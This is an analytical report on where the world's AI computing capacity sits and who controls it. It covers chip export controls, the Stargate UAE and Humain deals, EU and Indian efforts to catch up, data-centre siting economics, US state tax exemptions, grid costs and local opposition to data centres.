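Epoch AI published those shares in October 2026 and based them on customs records. People still often quote its older estimate, which gave the United States about three-quarters of the total and China 15% in May 2025. That estimate came from a list of large clusters that covered only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Because the methods differ, the two estimates don't show that either country's share has fallen.

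China's 10% is about twice the share that Chinese companies own in Epoch AI's count based on chip sales. That count leaves out smuggled chips, which probably explain part of the difference. Epoch's central estimate is that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, roughly a third of China's total. It made separate estimates from reports of chips leaving legal supply chains and reports of resale in China, and the two overlap substantially. Trade records also contain signs of smuggling. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

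Chinese chip makers can't yet replace foreign supply. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest.

The European Union had less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The study found that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seemed to have less computing power than the one Anthropic uses at New Carlisle, Indiana.

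Many countries have no AI chips that local companies can rent. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) mapped where cloud companies offer them to the public. It found them in 33 countries, as reported in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Of these, 24 had chips powerful enough to train AI models, and the other nine had only chips suited to running finished models. Brazil was the only country in South America with either kind, and South Africa the only one in Africa. About 160 of the UN's 193 members had neither, so their companies have to rent chips abroad, under another country's laws.

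The map shows whether a country has any AI chips for rent, but not how many. The United States had 26 of the 132 locations and the EU had 27, even though the United States has at least 14 times as much compute. Ordinary cloud data centres are also a poor guide to where AI chips are. In a 2023 pilot study, *The geography of AI compute* found cloud regions in 39 economies, but only 13 of the OECD's 38 member countries had cloud chips suitable for training.

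### Why speed matters more than cheap power

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to explain where companies put data centres. It estimates the value over 12 years of a hypothetical 100 MW site in each of ten countries. The inputs are the costs of chips, construction, cooling and on-site power, as well as running costs, taxes, expected revenue, and the time until the site can operate. The estimate for the United States is roughly $10 billion. The table shows how much different setbacks would reduce that value.

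| Setback at a 100 MW site in the United States | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $550 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| Typical state tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan, with 60% passed on to buyers | $172 million |
| On-site gas turbines cost twice as much | $168 million |

A site this size earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, or about $2.4 billion a year. A year's delay costs much less than that because most of the income comes later instead of disappearing. If the delay simply moved every payment back by a year, then:

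loss = V × r ÷ (1 + r)

Here V is the value of the site and r is the discount rate, the yearly return investors could get elsewhere. If V is $10 billion, a loss of $550 million implies a rate of about 5.8%. Investors who wanted 10% would lose about $910 million. An AI developer could lose more, because it would also have to wait to train its next model.

Electricity costs less than 5% of revenue in the model's standard US case, so it matters less than many people expect. Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80% of the upfront cost, and their prices are about the same everywhere, so India's low wages and construction costs save little.

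The time from project approval to running chips varies widely between countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put it at about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to prioritise AI projects. American developers can choose among 50 states and often generate their own power, which can save a year or more. The full wait is longer in each country because these estimates exclude the time needed for planning and land permits before approval.

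Small changes in these times rearrange the ranking:

| Change | Effect on rank |
|---|---|
| United States a year slower | Falls from 2nd to 5th |
| United States nine months faster | Rises from 2nd to 1st |
| India a year faster | Rises from 5th to 2nd |
| UAE 18 months slower | Falls from 1st to 4th |
| UAE a year slower, with the higher building and insurance costs of a long war | Falls from 1st to 6th |

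The ranking could easily change, partly because the gaps are small. The UAE's lead over the United States is only 3.5%, less than the 8.5% that a 5% rise in long-run revenue would add to a site's value. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative, since much of the data that companies use is private. A 100 MW site is also too small to train a frontier model. The finding that delay costs more than expensive power is more reliable than the order of the countries, because it doesn't depend on comparing construction records between countries.

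The model also assumes that chips are available, but a country outside the United States can spend as long getting permission to buy them as it does building the site.

### What a host country controls

A host government can tax a data centre, require its operator to work with local partners and make rules about where data must stay. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins argue that these powers make it better able to regulate AI than a government with no compute on its territory. But whether it controls the models that run there depends on who owns the chips, whose law applies to the operator, which customers the operator may serve and who can switch the site off.

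An American cloud company that owns a data centre in France also owns the chips in it and decides which customers to serve, within American export rules. French law covers the building, its staff and the data in it, but the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that the company stores anywhere in the world. According to the blog post *Sovereign Compute*, Microsoft's French subsidiary told a French Senate hearing under oath in June 2025 that it couldn't guarantee to keep data stored in France from US authorities. France could close the site or cut its power, while the company could disable it remotely and the US government could order the company to stop serving a customer.

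France would therefore have strong power to shut the site down but much less power to keep it running, which is a problem for a government that wants AI for its hospitals or army.

### Who may buy the chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since 2022. Under a 2023 rule, exporters need a licence to sell them to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the buyer is. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the rule by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore or the UAE. The US Commerce Department confirmed in May 2026 that the rule still applied, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq.

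Some sales to China are possible. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the US reviews applications to export certain chips. To sell Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, a company must show that the sale won't reduce the chip-making capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. China's government must also approve the import. Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s by early March 2026, when it reportedly paused to wait for that approval, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

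The Trump administration prefers individual deals with friendlier countries. In May 2025 it withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system that sorted countries into tiers and limited how many chips many of them could buy. It also set up the American AI exports programme to promote packages of American chips, models and services abroad. The programme offers other countries easier access to this technology, and more of them will come to depend on it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues complain that the administration has said little about how else it would help allies build compute.

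Congress may tighten the rules. Hancock (2026) reports in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* that senior members of both parties called for chip controls in the annual defence bill after Jensen Huang left Nvidia in November 2026. Another pending bill deals with customers who use controlled chips over the internet. According to PYMNTS's *National Security Concerns Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Development* (2026), regulators are increasingly asking whether this remote access should count as an export, even when the chips never leave the United States.

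China is preparing its own controls, and its October 2026 draft covers 23 AI technologies. For countries that rely on Chinese open-weight models, the most important part of the final rules will be how they treat new releases, because copies already downloaded will keep working.

### Stargate UAE

In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would be the largest outside the United States (U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025)). G42, an AI company backed by the Emirati state, leads the construction. Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt, which G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco. The chips depended on American permission, which came in stages:

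| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | The two governments agree on a framework for chip imports |
| October 2025 | American companies in the UAE, including Oracle, get the first licences, and G42 gets none |
| November 2025 | G42 gets approval to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips |
| May 2026 | The first chips under the framework arrive |
| July 2026 | The UAE government, G42 and approved American companies no longer need individual licences |

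The framework reportedly allowed the UAE to import up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 (Middle East AI News, *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*). In return, the UAE promised to invest as much in AI infrastructure in the United States as it did at home. A US official said the October licences came only after the UAE had made concrete plans to do so (NDTV, *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE*). The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that only data centres run by approved American operators could use the chips (Tom's Hardware, *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*).

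Under those terms, the UAE would own the land and buildings and supply the power, while American companies would run the machines and get four-fifths of the chips. The 35,000 chips that G42 could buy for itself were enough for a data centre of about 100 MW, or 2% of the planned campus. The department also attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but as of January 2026 it hadn't published them, according to the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026).

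The July 2026 rule gave the UAE much more freedom to buy American chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the country into Country Group A:5, which includes many long-standing American allies. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) describes the result as "near-unfettered access" for the Emirati government and G42. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, stresses that only approved entities qualify for the exemption. Both descriptions are accurate, because G42 can now buy as many chips as it can afford, but an Emirati start-up without approval can't use the exemption.

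The rule also affects who may use the campus. The limits on remote use from China were conditions of the old licences, and Just Security argues that they lapsed when G42 stopped needing licences. A Chinese company still needs a licence to buy the chips in the UAE, but renting time on G42's chips isn't a purchase. The article, which shares two authors with the Carnegie study, also argues that the United States gave up valuable control over compute for very little. It says the Trump family's business ties to G42's royal owner may have contributed to the decision, but doesn't show that they caused it. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become mostly American-owned, which would restore some US oversight.

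Several governments could still stop the campus or limit its use. The UAE could cut its power. The United States could withdraw the exemption, which would stop new chips from arriving but leave those already installed running. The United States could also order OpenAI to withhold a model from foreigners, as it ordered Anthropic to do in June 2026, leaving the UAE with a gigawatt of compute but not the model it wanted to run.

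Iran could destroy the campus. Its missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and a month later its armed forces named Stargate as a target in a video. The UAE now plans to replace the single campus with smaller, protected sites around the country, some underground, according to a Reuters report summarised in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). Reuters relied on unnamed sources and couldn't establish whether anyone had approved the plan.

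Construction has continued despite the war. Khazna, a G42 company, has finished the two buildings for the first 200 MW, or 4% of the 5 GW, and is preparing them for use, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The year-long wait for chips may not have delayed the project much, because there was no finished building to put them in. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, reports that the full campus could need power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. The UAE's advantage in speed may therefore not last through the later phases.

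### Saudi Arabia's Humain

Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, has announced more than it has delivered. In November 2025 it said it would buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and Elon Musk announced a 500 MW data centre with it. The same day, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* approved up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain, about 6% of the number it planned to buy. The UAE received a licence exemption in July 2026 but Saudi Arabia did not, so Humain still needs licences.

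In October 2026, Humain and Nvidia announced a more modest plan for about 27,000 chips and 84 MW, with most of the deployment starting in mid-2027. An unnamed American customer will use 50 MW, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Humain will act mainly as a landlord, as G42 does for OpenAI, and keep about 40% of the capacity for other uses.

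Humain has more control over its existing assets than over what it can buy. Its shareholders are Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and the state oil company Aramco. Aramco paid $2.6 billion for a 49% stake (Arab News, *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain*, 2026), which values Humain at about $5.3 billion. That is roughly what 140 MW of compute would cost at Epoch's rate for OpenAI's sites. In November 2026 Humain signed $667 million of financing with a state infrastructure fund (Arab News, *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, 2026). Saudi Arabia can find more money than that, but funding alone isn't enough to get a licence.

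### Attempts to catch up

The European Union has committed about €7 billion between 2021 and 2027 to EuroHPC, its joint supercomputing programme, as Bianchini and colleagues note. EuroHPC supports "AI factories", which give researchers and companies access to public supercomputers. The EU has separately proposed up to five much larger "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 AI chips.

Construction had not begun on any of the gigafactories by June 2026. The European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in June 2025, the month the first Nvidia chips arrived at OpenAI's site in Abilene. By December, Abilene was running about 100,000 chips, as many as one gigafactory would have, while the Commission was still preparing its formal call for proposals, which it later delayed again. Abilene has roughly quadrupled its power since December, so the five gigafactories together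 would be only about 25% larger than Abilene is now if they used the same chips.

Private companies are building more of Europe's compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates that European sites of at least 10 MW will total about 2 GW at the end of 2026 and nearly 21 GW by 2031, with 37% of the 2031 capacity in France. The forecast assumes that companies will finish most of the projects they have announced, which is generous given the record in other countries. Even then, Europe would have a smaller share of world compute than the countries outside the United States, China and Europe, which together would have about 11%. Some of the funding also comes from outside Europe, including from the Emirati fund MGX, which is backing a French data-centre project worth more than $30 billion.

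India subsidises users and seeks to attract foreign companies to build data centres. Its IndiaAI programme provides vouchers that help people rent chips from existing commercial suppliers, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. Like research grants for renting compute, vouchers work quickly but add no chips by themselves, so in a shortage suppliers may capture some of the subsidy by charging higher rents.

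India is trying to attract builders with a 20-year tax holiday for foreign data-centre operators that serve customers worldwide. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that this could save a 100 MW site more than $500 million, nearly as much as an American site would lose from a year's delay. They would prefer India to speed up approvals, which would cost the government much less. Long-distance power lines in India typically take 30 to 36 months to build, not counting delays from land disputes. Amazon has nevertheless committed $12.7 billion to India through 2030, and Microsoft $3 billion for 2025 and 2026. These investments will give Indian companies more local compute, which American companies will own.

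Brazil's AI plan for 2024 to 2028 sets aside about 23 billion reais, or roughly $4 billion. Of this, 5.7 billion reais is for a government cloud run by two state companies, Serpro and Dataprev, with a supercomputer to train models in Portuguese. Another 2.3 billion is for data centres that run on renewable energy, mainly in the poorer north and northeast. If Brazil spent all 5.7 billion on compute at Epoch's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt, it would get less than 30 MW. That is far too little to train a frontier model, but enough to adapt open-weight models to Portuguese and run them for public services.

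### What sovereign compute can buy

Supporters of sovereign compute want countries to control their own AI capacity, alone or with allies. Countries can't stockpile AI services as they do oil, so a country that relies on foreign suppliers could lose access in a crisis or face higher prices. A local data centre also gives the host country something to tax, which would matter more if AI shifted income from workers to companies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that hosts will have a substantial say over how developers test their models and what values they build into them. The reported terms of the UAE deal give little support to this claim, since they cover chips, investment and security and leave OpenAI in charge of its models.

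The main objection to building data centres at home is that a country may replace one foreign supplier with another. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu separate three levels of sovereignty: whether the compute is in the country, whether a domestic company owns it, and where its chips come from. A government can bring compute into the country by inviting an American company to build there, and it can secure domestic ownership by paying for its own data centre. It can't secure a domestic supply of chips in any reasonable time, because Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips and TSMC makes nearly all the leading ones.

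Many suppliers of sovereign compute are the same companies that governments want to depend on less. Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle all sell "sovereign clouds", and Amazon plans to spend €7.8 billion on its European one, according to The Republic of Agora (2025). Nvidia was on track to earn $20 billion in a year from countries building their own AI infrastructure. Brookings (2026), an American think tank, concludes that full AI sovereignty isn't practical because every stage, from minerals to models, has its own chokepoints. It recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country works out where it depends on others, finds more than one supplier and uses technical standards that let it switch between them.

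The objection is right about frontier AI, but it treats all dependence as equally dangerous. Suppliers can cut off some things much faster than others:

| What a country relies on | What a supplier or its government could do | How soon service would suffer |
|---|---|---|
| A closed model through an API | Close the accounts | The same day |
| A foreign company's cloud on its territory | Disable the service remotely | Within days |
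| Its own chips and an open-weight model | Refuse to sell new chips and parts | Over several years |

Chips that a country owns keep working after an export ban, though they wear out and newer AI models may need better chips. The country would therefore have time to find another supplier or negotiate. It would have almost no time if the US government ordered a developer to cut off foreign users. A local data centre run by an American company protects against a broken undersea cable, but much less against such an order.

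Owning chips at the scale of Stargate UAE is expensive, but a government that wants dependable AI for essential services needs far fewer. If it accepted a model some months behind the best, it could start with the about 18 H100s needed to load Kimi K3 and add more for each service that relied on it.

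## What governments give the projects and what the public gets back

Brazil's AI plan will cost about $4 billion over five years. Texas and Georgia expect to give up almost as much revenue in 2026 alone by exempting data-centre equipment from sales tax. These exemptions are the best-documented form of American public support for AI data centres. Unlike Brazil's plan, they leave the government with no compute of its own.

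### How the support works

| Form of support | How it works | Example | Does it favour large firms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax exemptions | Owners skip sales tax on equipment or get back part of their property tax | Kansas exempts data centres costing over $250 million for 20 years | Yes, if there is a minimum size |
| Faster permits | Agencies shorten or coordinate their reviews | A July 2025 executive order covers data centres that add more than 100 MW of demand | Yes, because smaller sites don't qualify |
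| Federal land | The government provides a site | PORTS-Pike, partly on Energy Department land | Yes, because few companies can fill such sites |
| Grid priority | Regulators review some connections sooner | In October 2025 the energy secretary proposed this for large users that can cut their demand or bring their own power | Yes, if they can pay for power plants |
| Government contracts | Agencies buy AI services | In 2025 the Pentagon signed deals worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Yes, but the sums are small for these companies |
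| Loans and guarantees | The government lends money or promises to repay lenders | A $1 billion federal loan to restart a Pennsylvania reactor whose power Microsoft will buy | Yes, indirectly |
| Equity stakes | The government takes shares | About 10% of the chip maker Intel, in August 2025 | It helps an established chip maker, not data-centre owners directly |

The Kansas terms come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground*, a guide for local governments. Robinson writes in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* that around 38 to 40 states have similar exemptions.

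The 2025 federal tax law also lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the first year. At the 21% corporate rate, a company that buys $1 billion of servers can cut that year's tax bill by $210 million instead of spreading the saving over several years. Google and Meta have large profits to set the deduction against. A start-up with no taxable profit can't use the deduction until it makes one, although it may benefit a little if it rents chips from a company that passes on some of the saving.

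### The dispute over a federal guarantee

In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. The next month its finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal event that a federal "backstop" could help pay for chips. Under such a backstop, taxpayers would have covered lenders' losses if OpenAI defaulted.

Critics saw this as a bailout agreed in advance. Friar soon said OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop and that her word choice had confused the point. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout. He argued that the country had at least five major frontier developers and that others would replace any that failed. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, though it had discussed guarantees for American chip factories. He also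 suggested that governments might build and own AI infrastructure, in which case they should receive the profits.

A government guarantee could have saved OpenAI up to $2.75 billion a year on every $100 billion it borrowed, if the guarantee had cut interest rates by as much as Broadcom's backstop may have done for Anthropic's chip debt. Nvidia and Broadcom have since taken on some of this kind of risk for OpenAI and Anthropic, so their shareholders would now bear losses that taxpayers might have borne.

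Some federal credit remained possible despite the dispute. The July 2025 order had already directed the Commerce Department to start offering financial support to large data-centre projects, with loans and guarantees among the options.

### What the tax exemptions cost

States have badly underestimated the cost of their exemptions:

| State | Earlier forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | About $130 million for 2025 | More than $1 billion |
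| Georgia | About $330 million for the 2026 fiscal year | $2.5 billion |
| Virginia | About $1.5 million a year, made in 2008 | $750 million in 2023 |

The Texas figures come from AJC's *Data Surge* (2026), and the Virginia figures from Popular Information's *How data centers are blowing a hole in state budgets*. Georgia raised its estimate by 664%, according to a report by Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies, quoted by AutoInformed. The earlier Georgia figure in the table is calculated from that percentage.

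A state in effect estimates the loss by multiplying untaxed purchases by its tax rate. Cobler and Mahajan (2026) report in *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break* that Texas will forgo at least $1.3 billion this year and $3.2 billion over the next two. At the state's 6.25% rate, $1.3 billion corresponds to about $21 billion of purchases. The forecasts were wrong mainly because forecasters didn't expect companies to buy so much. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made an estimated $360 billion of capital investments in a single year, according to Good Jobs First's *Cloudy Data, Costly Deals*, as quoted by beSpacific.

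No reliable national total exists for losses from data center tax breaks, because 14 states don't disclose theirs (States Newsroom, *Many states don’t report losses from data center tax breaks, study says*, 2026). Illinois used to publish an annual figure but stopped in the 2023 fiscal year, even as the number of projects with the exemption rose from six in 2020 to 27 in 2024 (Fortune, 2026).

Supporters of the exemptions reject the word "subsidy". The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) argues that states almost always exempt business equipment from sales tax, and that data centres get the same treatment. The principle is reasonable, since taxing both a company's equipment and its products makes customers pay tax on a tax. But it doesn't justify limiting the exemptions to large projects. In Kansas, a small firm may pay tax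 on the same server that a $250 million data centre buys tax-free.

The loss estimates also assume that companies would have built in the same state without the exemption. If some would have gone elsewhere, the true loss is smaller. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, a year's delay costs a site much more than losing typical state incentives, so an exemption is unlikely to outweigh a much faster grid connection. It could still affect which of two similar states a company chooses. Collins (2026) reports in *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* that repeals could raise project costs by 7% or more.

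Some companies will build without local tax breaks. Microsoft declined all property-tax breaks in St. Joseph County, Indiana, according to Beecher Local's *Cautionary advice to governments granting overzealous tax breaks* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Backlash Spurs Review of Data Center Tax Breaks* (2026) mentions signs that much of the construction would go ahead without tax breaks.

If every state repealed its tax exemption for data centres, the country would probably lose few of them, but a state that acted alone might lose some to its neighbours. The AI Now Institute's *Repeal Tax Subsidies Given to AI Firms and Data Center Speculators* proposes that the federal government bar data centres from receiving state and local incentives, which would remove that risk.

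Several states have begun changing how they tax data centres without waiting for the others. Ohio's governor has suspended new tax exemptions, and Washington's governor wants to end that state's last remaining one. In Texas, 23 of the 31 state senators support a bill to repeal the state's exemption. Virginia has kept its exemption but introduced the country's first statewide tax on data centres' electricity use, according to *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* (Taylor, 2026).

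### One site in full

Meta gets back 80% of the city property tax on its data centre in El Paso, Texas. The Federation of American Scientists reports the total value of the city and county incentives, and the investment and jobs Meta must maintain to keep them.

| | First phase | All phases |
|---|---|---|
| Value of incentives | About $110 million | Up to $550 million |
| Required investment | $800 million | $800 million |
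| Required permanent jobs | 50 | 50 |
| Length of the deal | 15 years | 35 years |
| Incentives per required job | $2.2 million | Up to $11 million |
| Incentives per job per year | $147,000 | Up to $314,000 |

Meta may employ more people than the minimum. If it employs 100 in the first phase, the incentives come to $1.1 million per job. The $11 million figure is also less alarming than it looks, because the rebate is a share of Meta's tax bill. It can reach $550 million only if Meta builds a great deal, which would also increase the value of the city's 20%.

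The totals exclude road reimbursements and the state sales-tax exemption. El Paso will reimburse up to $7.5 million of road costs, or $150,000 per required job. If equipment made up 80% of the $800 million and all of it qualified for the exemption, Meta would save $40 million, or another $800,000 per job. With both included, the first phase would cost the public about $3.2 million per required job.

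Cost per job is a poor test of the deal by itself, since the city also wants tax revenue. Suppose the site would owe T in property tax, the city returns a share r of it, and p is the probability that Meta would have gone elsewhere without the rebate:

revenue with the rebate = (1 − r) × T

expected revenue without it = (1 − p) × T

El Paso's 80% rebate raises its expected revenue only if there was more than an 80% chance that Meta would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Wages and other taxes lower that threshold, while the cost of serving the site raises it.

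### Jobs and local taxes

Finished data centres employ few people. OpenAI and SB Energy expect 2,500 long-term jobs at PORTS-Pike, or about 310 per gigawatt. At Epoch's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the campus would cost around $300 billion, or $120 million per job. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that SpaceX's planned chip factory in Grimes County, Texas, is supposed to create 3,000 jobs for $16.8 billion, or $5.6 million each. All these job numbers are promises, but modest errors in them would not close the gap in cost per job.

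Developers reply that construction employs many more people. OpenAI expects 35,000 construction jobs at PORTS-Pike over six years, and the developer of a St. Louis project expects 1,050, followed by 200 permanent jobs. The construction jobs are a benefit, but they are temporary, and specialist builders may come from other regions.

Local taxes can bring in much more than wages do, depending on what the local government gives away. The Federation of American Scientists compared ten agreements with developers, most of them obtained through public-records requests. St. Louis gave no tax breaks and expects $432 million over ten years. Cedar Rapids, Iowa, expects up to $1 billion in property tax but plans to return about $529 million over 20 years, leaving $471 million. Marysville, Ohio, fully exempts each new building for 15 years in exchange for payments that start at about $1.2 million a year.

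These are also forecasts, and councils find it hard to value buildings full of equipment. Critics have accused Fulton County, Georgia, of undervaluing data centres for tax purposes, which would lower the centres' taxes even without an official exemption.

### Electricity bills

The best evidence on electricity costs comes from PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. PJM holds capacity auctions, in which it pays power plants to be available in a future year. Its independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, compares each auction's cost with an estimate of what it would have been without existing and expected data centres.

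| Auction | Total cost | Due to data centres | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| July 2026 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |
| Last four auctions | $63.6 billion | $29.4 billion | 46% |

The December figures come from Utility Dive and the others from BTW Media. People quote the same estimate either as data centres' share of the cost, which was 40% in December, or as the percentage by which they raised it, which was about 65%.

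Nearly all of the December increase, about $6.2 billion, was for data centres not yet built. If developers cancel some of them, customers will have paid to keep power plants available for demand that never came. Most of the money goes to existing plants. According to Power Magazine, only 525 MW of the roughly 138,000 MW selected in the July auction was new or upgraded capacity.

From January to July 2026, data centres raised capacity costs by $10.48 per megawatt-hour, which was 9% of the wholesale price (Utility Dive (2026)). A household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year would pay about $105 more if its supplier passed on the full average cost. The monitor's figure leaves out any effect on energy prices and transmission, so the total could be higher.

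Some households will pay less. PJM points out that many suppliers own power plants or have separate contracts, so they don't pay the auction price for all their capacity. Southern Maryland News Net's *Data Center Power Demand Expected to Add Billions in Costs* (2026) reports that the effect varies by state, utility and customer. Data centres are also only partly why bills are rising. Their capacity costs can explain at most 28% of a one-year rise of about $37 per megawatt-hour in the wholesale price.

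The industry's main reply is that data centres cover their own costs. OpenAI's *Stargate Community* says its Michigan campus will help pay the fixed costs of the grid, which could benefit the utility's other customers. This is plausible for local wires and substations. But a developer that pays its full bill can still raise the auction price for everyone else. To prevent that, the monitor wants new data centres to bring their own generation, or PJM to buy power for them separately through 15-year contracts. Either rule would protect households, but it would also favour developers that can afford power plants or sign long contracts.

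### Did anyone ask for access?

The Federation of American Scientists describes what the ten agreements require on payments, taxes, jobs and infrastructure. In its account, no developer has to reserve compute for researchers, share profits with the public or offer open terms to small firms. Local governments asked for things they were used to negotiating over, such as roads, water and fire engines. Frederick County, Maryland, got more than $110 million for schools, parks, a training centre and other local projects. The developer there must also publicly support any future state bill to tax data-centre equipment.

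Federal conditions mostly concern security. PYMNTS reports that the government screens foreign investors in data centres and expects operators to check who their customers are. These rules can exclude some investors and customers, but they don't give anyone a right to use the compute.

OpenAI's $84 million of Codex credits for Ohio students, which last for one academic year, are the closest thing to an access benefit at PORTS-Pike. OpenAI presents the credits as its own contribution, not as a condition of using federal land. OpenAI and SB Energy have also promised $80 million in community grants, about 0.03% of the campus's estimated cost. Axios' *OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia* (2026) reports that OpenAI has promised another $80 million for local priorities at a 3.2 GW site in that state.

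Reserving a small share of a project's compute for researchers could help them a great deal. One percent of PORTS-Pike is 80 MW. At Abilene's ratio of chips to power, that would provide about 99,000 H100-equivalents, around 18 times as many as Britain's Isambard-AI has. The tenant would probably want lower rent or more public help in return, and someone would have to pay for electricity and staff.

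Pike County has little reason to bargain for this because most of the researchers who would benefit live elsewhere, so a state or the federal government would have to do it. New York has so far paid for a research computing centre through Empire AI instead of trying to get compute from private projects.

Examples of the public sharing in profits are also hard to find. The government owns shares in Intel and will gain if they rise, but Intel doesn't train frontier models, and the shares give the public no claim on the profits of OpenAI or its landlords.

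### The political response

Local opposition grew quickly in 2026. Of the 42 local measures that the Federation of American Scientists reviewed, 33 dated from that year. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, where OpenAI has a Stargate site, 66% of voters chose to require a public vote before the city offers developers tax incentives. In June, Monterey Park, California, became the first American city to ban data centres by popular vote. New York's governor issued the first statewide moratorium in July, though one very large project is exempt, according to Compute Forecast's *New York Banned Data Centers—Except This Massive Project*.

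On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres. In 40 of them, voters favoured restrictions or opposed development, according to Mesa's *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (2026). Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) reports that of the 34 governors whose races had been called, 12, including the winners in Texas, Georgia and New Mexico, supported bans or moratoriums.

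More than 300 local bans have so far delayed only three projects, with a total capacity of 2.3 GW, compared with the 38 GW that companies expect to open in 2027 (Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*). Many of the bans are probably in places where nobody had planned a large site, and developers can often build elsewhere, though statewide limits would be harder to avoid.

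Texas, which has about a quarter of the country's planned AI data-centre construction, is the most important test. Governor Greg Abbott stopped environmental permits for data centres in September 2026, pending reviews of their power and water use. He lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, and the state was issuing permits again by 16 November, before the grid operator had published its findings.

Hinojosa plans to pause new permits until the legislature passes protections for residents. She takes office on 19 January 2027, and most laws passed next spring wouldn't take effect until September. As governor she can replace Abbott's directives and choose who chairs the environmental and utility commissions, but she has said she can't stop data centres that already have permits.

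Developers therefore have good reason to hurry. In Cleanview's newsletter, Thomas (2026) reports that Texas approved about 5 GW of gas plants for data centres within days of restarting approvals. Half the permitted capacity at OpenAI's Shackelford County site could run Abilene. Thomas expects Texas to approve another 4 to 8 GW before Hinojosa takes office.

OpenAI responded to the elections within two days by promising to pay the full cost of electricity and grid upgrades at future campuses it owns and operates, and to protect other customers if it cancels or delays a project. It also promised to cut its use when the grid is under strain and to stop asking local officials for broad non-disclosure agreements, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*. The promise to pay does not cover buildings that other companies own, which hold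 most of OpenAI's compute. At PORTS-Pike, for example, SB Energy has to pay for the grid upgrades.

OpenAI also wants lawmakers to make some of these promises compulsory for the whole industry. That would make them enforceable, which company pledges usually aren't. It could also burden smaller competitors, although those with small sites would need fewer new power lines.

### Would building less reduce concentration?

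Limits on new data centres would slow the largest developers, because they need the most new capacity. If a pause delayed much of OpenAI's planned capacity, the company's share of the world's compute would grow more slowly, and competitors would have more time to catch up.

But those competitors also need data-centre space. Vacancy in the main American markets has fallen to 1.4% of 10.9 GW, according to Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*. That leaves newcomers competing for about 150 MW, less than a fifth of Abilene's capacity. A pause would make existing sites more valuable and let their owners charge more.

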